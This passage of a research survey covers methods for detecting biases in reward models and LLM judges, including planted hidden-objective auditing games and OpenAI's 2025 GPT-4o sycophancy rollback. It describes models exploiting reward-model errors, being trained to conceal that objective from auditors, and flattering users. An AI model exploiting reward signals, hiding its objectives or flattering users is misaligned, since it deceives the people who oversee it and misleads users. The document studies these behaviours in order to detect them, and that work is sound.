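Using a separate confirmation set also saves data. With a Bonferroni correction for 320 features, detecting a 55% preference takes about 2,100 pairs per feature, or 680,000 in total. If we instead try each feature on 100 pairs and then test the best ten on 1,300 fresh pairs each, we need only 45,000. But the first stage misses many small tilts. A feature that truly wins 55% of the time has only about a one-in-five chance of reaching the top ten, even if no other feature has a tilt.

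Wang and colleagues checked their results in two stages. They first tested the ten finalists from each topic on new prompts, with a Bonferroni correction, then removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind. This left 17 features from 7 of the 20 topics. Because this stage had also selected features, they tested the 17 again on a third set of prompts. Three language models added the features, and a feature passed only if the results were significant with at least two of them. Ten of the 17 passed.

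The table shows six of the 17. The ranges cover the three rewriting models.

| Feature added | Topic | Change in score | Judge prefers it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.0 to +1.3 | 2% | Yes |
| Unsourced quotation from an official | Made-up events | +1.1 to +1.3 | 8–18% | Yes |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.6 to +1.0 | 11–12% | Yes |
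| Advice to see a mental health professional | Conspiracy theories | +2.5 to +3.2 | 17–26% | Yes |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.9 to +1.0 | 50% | No |
| Long paragraphs instead of short bullets | TikTok ideas | +0.3 to +6.4 | 18–33% | No |

A lead of 1.2 on the Bradley-Terry scale corresponds to a 77% chance that the answer with triple spaces beats the normal one, but the judge almost never preferred the triple-spaced answer.

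The preference for triple spaces depends heavily on the topic. The extra spaces clearly raised scores in 11 of the 20 topics and clearly lowered them in seven, with the largest drop, 3.7 points, for workplace emails. The average effect over all topics is only +0.07, so a test that gave each topic equal weight would probably have found no bias.

Fresh prompts don't correct errors made by the rewriting model. Long paragraphs raised the score by 6.4 points when GPT-5 mini wrote them, but by 0.3 and 1.0 points when the other two models did. The search used only GPT-5 mini, so it may have selected features for side effects of that model's edits. In 12 of the 17 cases, the effect was largest with GPT-5 mini, about twice as many as chance would produce. The larger effects could also mean that GPT-5 mini makes stronger edits. Each pair compares an original answer with a single rewrite, so any other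 change that all three models tend to make, such as tidying the text, could still distort the results.

*BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) used a much looser rule to search for biases in language models that act as judges. The method added each candidate feature to the wrong answers in a benchmark and kept the feature if the judge made any more errors than before. A feature with no effect would pass this test nearly half the time. The search kept between 14 and 48 features per judge, with the most for Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose original error rate of 48.6% was close to that of random guessing.

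Lai and colleagues found fewer biases in larger Qwen2.5 models and concluded that stronger models are less affected. That may be true, but the counts are weak evidence for it because nobody knows how many of the features passed by chance. They also measured the average rise in errors on the same questions they had used to select the features, so their estimate of the rise is probably too high.

Another way to check the results of a search is to use them to correct the reward model. *RewardExplainer* identified six possible biases from 50 pairs of answers, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious language. Training on data built from these six made three reward models more robust on two bias benchmarks. This suggests that the list was useful as a whole, but some of the six could still be false discoveries.

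### When the reference judge leans too

A search based on disagreement can't find a bias that the reward model and the judge share. For example, the language models that Bharadwaj and colleagues used as judges usually chose the more agreeable answer, unlike people. If the search used one of them as its judge, $J$ would be above 0.5 for agreement, so the search could not report a reward model's preference for agreement, however strong.

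The judge's own dislikes can also produce false findings. In some of the pairs about conspiracy theories, the original answer was just "I can't help with that", and the rewrite added advice to see a mental health professional if the topic was causing distress. Readers will disagree about whether the addition is condescending or kinder than a bare refusal. Wang and colleagues expected the choice of judge to matter little and printed examples for readers to check, but they didn't measure human preferences for these pairs.

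Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, added 12 kinds of bias to test answers and found that current LLM judges were susceptible to many of them. One remedy in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) is to warn the judge about a particular bias, but this requires knowing which bias to name.

Lai and colleagues used a benchmark with objectively correct answers, so which answer was better was not a matter of taste. Bias is still hard to separate from task difficulty in their results. Qwen2.5-14B's error rate rose from 37.7% to 47.8% when the wrong answers had the added features. The judge may have favoured the features, or they may have made the answers harder to compare, which would also push the error rate towards 50%. Llama 3.1 8B's 61.5% error rate on programming questions is better evidence of a bias, because guessing would produce only 50%.

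*UNMASK* (2026) searched RewardBench 2 for surface features that predict which answer the benchmark marks as better. Apologetic refusals predicted the label perfectly in the safety questions, and headers predicted it strongly in the factual ones. A reward model could therefore agree with these labels partly because it has learned the surface features.

### Four teams look for a hidden objective

Nobody has a full list of a finished assistant's tilts, so it is hard to judge how well people can find them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) therefore gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku a known flaw and asked four teams to find it.

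The researchers first trained the model on invented documents describing 52 fictional errors in reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with a simulated reward model.

The model also began to exploit the other five errors, although this training never rewarded it for doing so. It exploited new errors described in a news article in the prompt as well. Versions that hadn't learned from the documents did this much less. The model had apparently learned a general objective, to do whatever the documents or prompt described as scoring well with reward models, and not just 47 separate habits. Further training taught it to hide this objective when questioned.

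The teams knew nothing about the flaw. The model had an odd tendency to end poems with a stanza about the poem itself. To succeed, a team had to trace this tendency to the reward model errors and list more than 90% of those errors. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model had learned about the errors.

| Team | Access | Hours | Total researcher-hours | Found the objective |
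|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model weights and training data | 1.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| 2 | Model weights and training data | 11 | 31 | Yes |
| 3 | Same, but no sparse autoencoders | 6 | 10 | Yes |
| 4 | Conversations with the model only | Over 14 | Over 70 | No |

Sparse autoencoders, which Movva and colleagues applied to preference data, can also split a model's internal activity into features. A researcher on Team 1 gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which features became active. The researcher found the documents about reward model errors directly, because one of these features was also active on them.

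Team 2 first collected the model's odd habits, such as adding film recommendations to unrelated answers. A prompt listing these habits activated a similar feature. Team 3 wrote the opening words of the model's replies to look like the model's private notes about what not to mention. The continuations referred to reward models and a fictional Oxford study, which gave the team keywords for searching the data. The team had found the documents slightly earlier through a shortcut, because the language model that wrote them had reused an invented person's name.

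Team 4 identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the data, the team couldn't rule out that developers had trained each odd behaviour into the model directly.

Training data probably helped more in this experiment than it would in finding a tilt caused by feedback. About 450 of the 4.5 million texts in the pretraining sample described the fictional errors in plain words. Preference labels contain no such descriptions, so a keyword search wouldn't find a bias in them. In a later analysis, Marks and colleagues found that an ordinary search by meaning could have replaced the sparse autoencoder for some of the prompts that worked. There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so their times are weak evidence of which technique is best.

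Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training with Llama 3.3 70B, using direct preference optimization instead of reinforcement learning. Their model also exploited the held-out errors, but it concealed its objective better. When prompted to continue a third-person description of its own behaviour, the original model revealed information about the errors in 11.4% of samples, while the new model almost never did. A method that reveals a planted flaw in one model may therefore fail on another model with the same flaw.

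### Planting many kinds of behaviour

Human auditors can't repeat a game once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor instead, which let them run thousands of audits. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery and deferring to users who are wrong. They trained four models for each behaviour, one for each pairing of two ways to teach it (example conversations or documents describing it) with two ways to train the model to conceal it.

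The auditor investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. Each investigation ended with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour and counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many replies with the opening words supplied | 51.6% |
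| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing internal activity to encourage honesty | 22.3% |

In the three best tools, a second language model wrote a varied set of inputs. When the auditor had to write the inputs itself, the same techniques worked no better than ordinary conversation. The auditor often didn't use them, or supplied opening words the audited model would probably have written anyway.

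The gains also depended on how the researchers had trained the model. Averaged over the tools, the auditor succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models, which were trained on documents. On the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and given the stronger concealment training, it succeeded 22.2% of the time, and no tool improved on ordinary conversation with the model by more than about two percentage points. Tilts from real preference data may be even harder to find, because they come from many small influences instead of a dedicated set of examples.

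Flattery was easy to find because it appeared in ordinary replies. The auditor found deference to users in only 17 of 64 audits when it used ordinary conversation, but in 41 of 64 when it used Petri's summaries, which cover longer conversations. The summaries also made it miss other behaviours, because it tended to follow Petri's suggestions instead of exploring.

These success rates don't count false discoveries. An auditor can get nine of its ten guesses wrong and still succeed. An auditor that listed sycophancy for every model would probably get credit whenever the planted behaviour was deference. In one case, the auditor mistook growing enthusiasm over a conversation for sycophancy. On a real model, where nobody knows the answer, each guess would need its own test on new prompts.

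### The April 2025 sycophancy release

A bias can also reach users when developers know its name but don't test for it. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later began withdrawing it. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

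The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called this an early assessment and didn't report retraining the model without each change, so it is unknown how much of the sycophancy user feedback caused.

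OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users, which relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. But the trial used the same kind of feedback as the new reward. If users prefer agreement, a more sycophantic model will do better on both, so the trial was not an independent check.

Some expert testers warned that the model "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which nobody explicitly flagged in internal testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company trusted the positive results from users and released the model.

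Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and allow problems with personality, reliability or deception to block a launch, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates.

A later OpenAI study supports the idea that ordinary users' preferences can reward agreement. In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) searched for written marking guides that would make a language model reproduce a reward model's choices. For a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT users, a high-scoring guide favoured accepting the user's premise and confidently confirming their view. For one trained on experts' preferences, a high-scoring guide emphasised accuracy more and warned against excessive validation.

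The two groups judged different prompts and answers, so differences between the people may not fully explain the contrast. The guides for ordinary users matched about 76% of the reward model's choices on new pairs, but this doesn't show that every item in a guide matters. A tester could check the item about premises by changing only whether an answer accepts the user's premise.

OpenAI later found a tilt that nobody would have thought to test for. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed the word a few times asked colleagues to include it in their investigation. They later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin", a rate per response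 about 78 times that of all other responses.

To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward for the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the answers with these words in 76.2% of the datasets. Those answers may also have differed in other ways, since a playful answer is more likely to mention a goblin. During training, the habit also spread to answers without the Nerdy instructions, where this reward didn't apply. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training. When employees noticed goblins in that model's answers too, OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them in Codex, its programming assistant.
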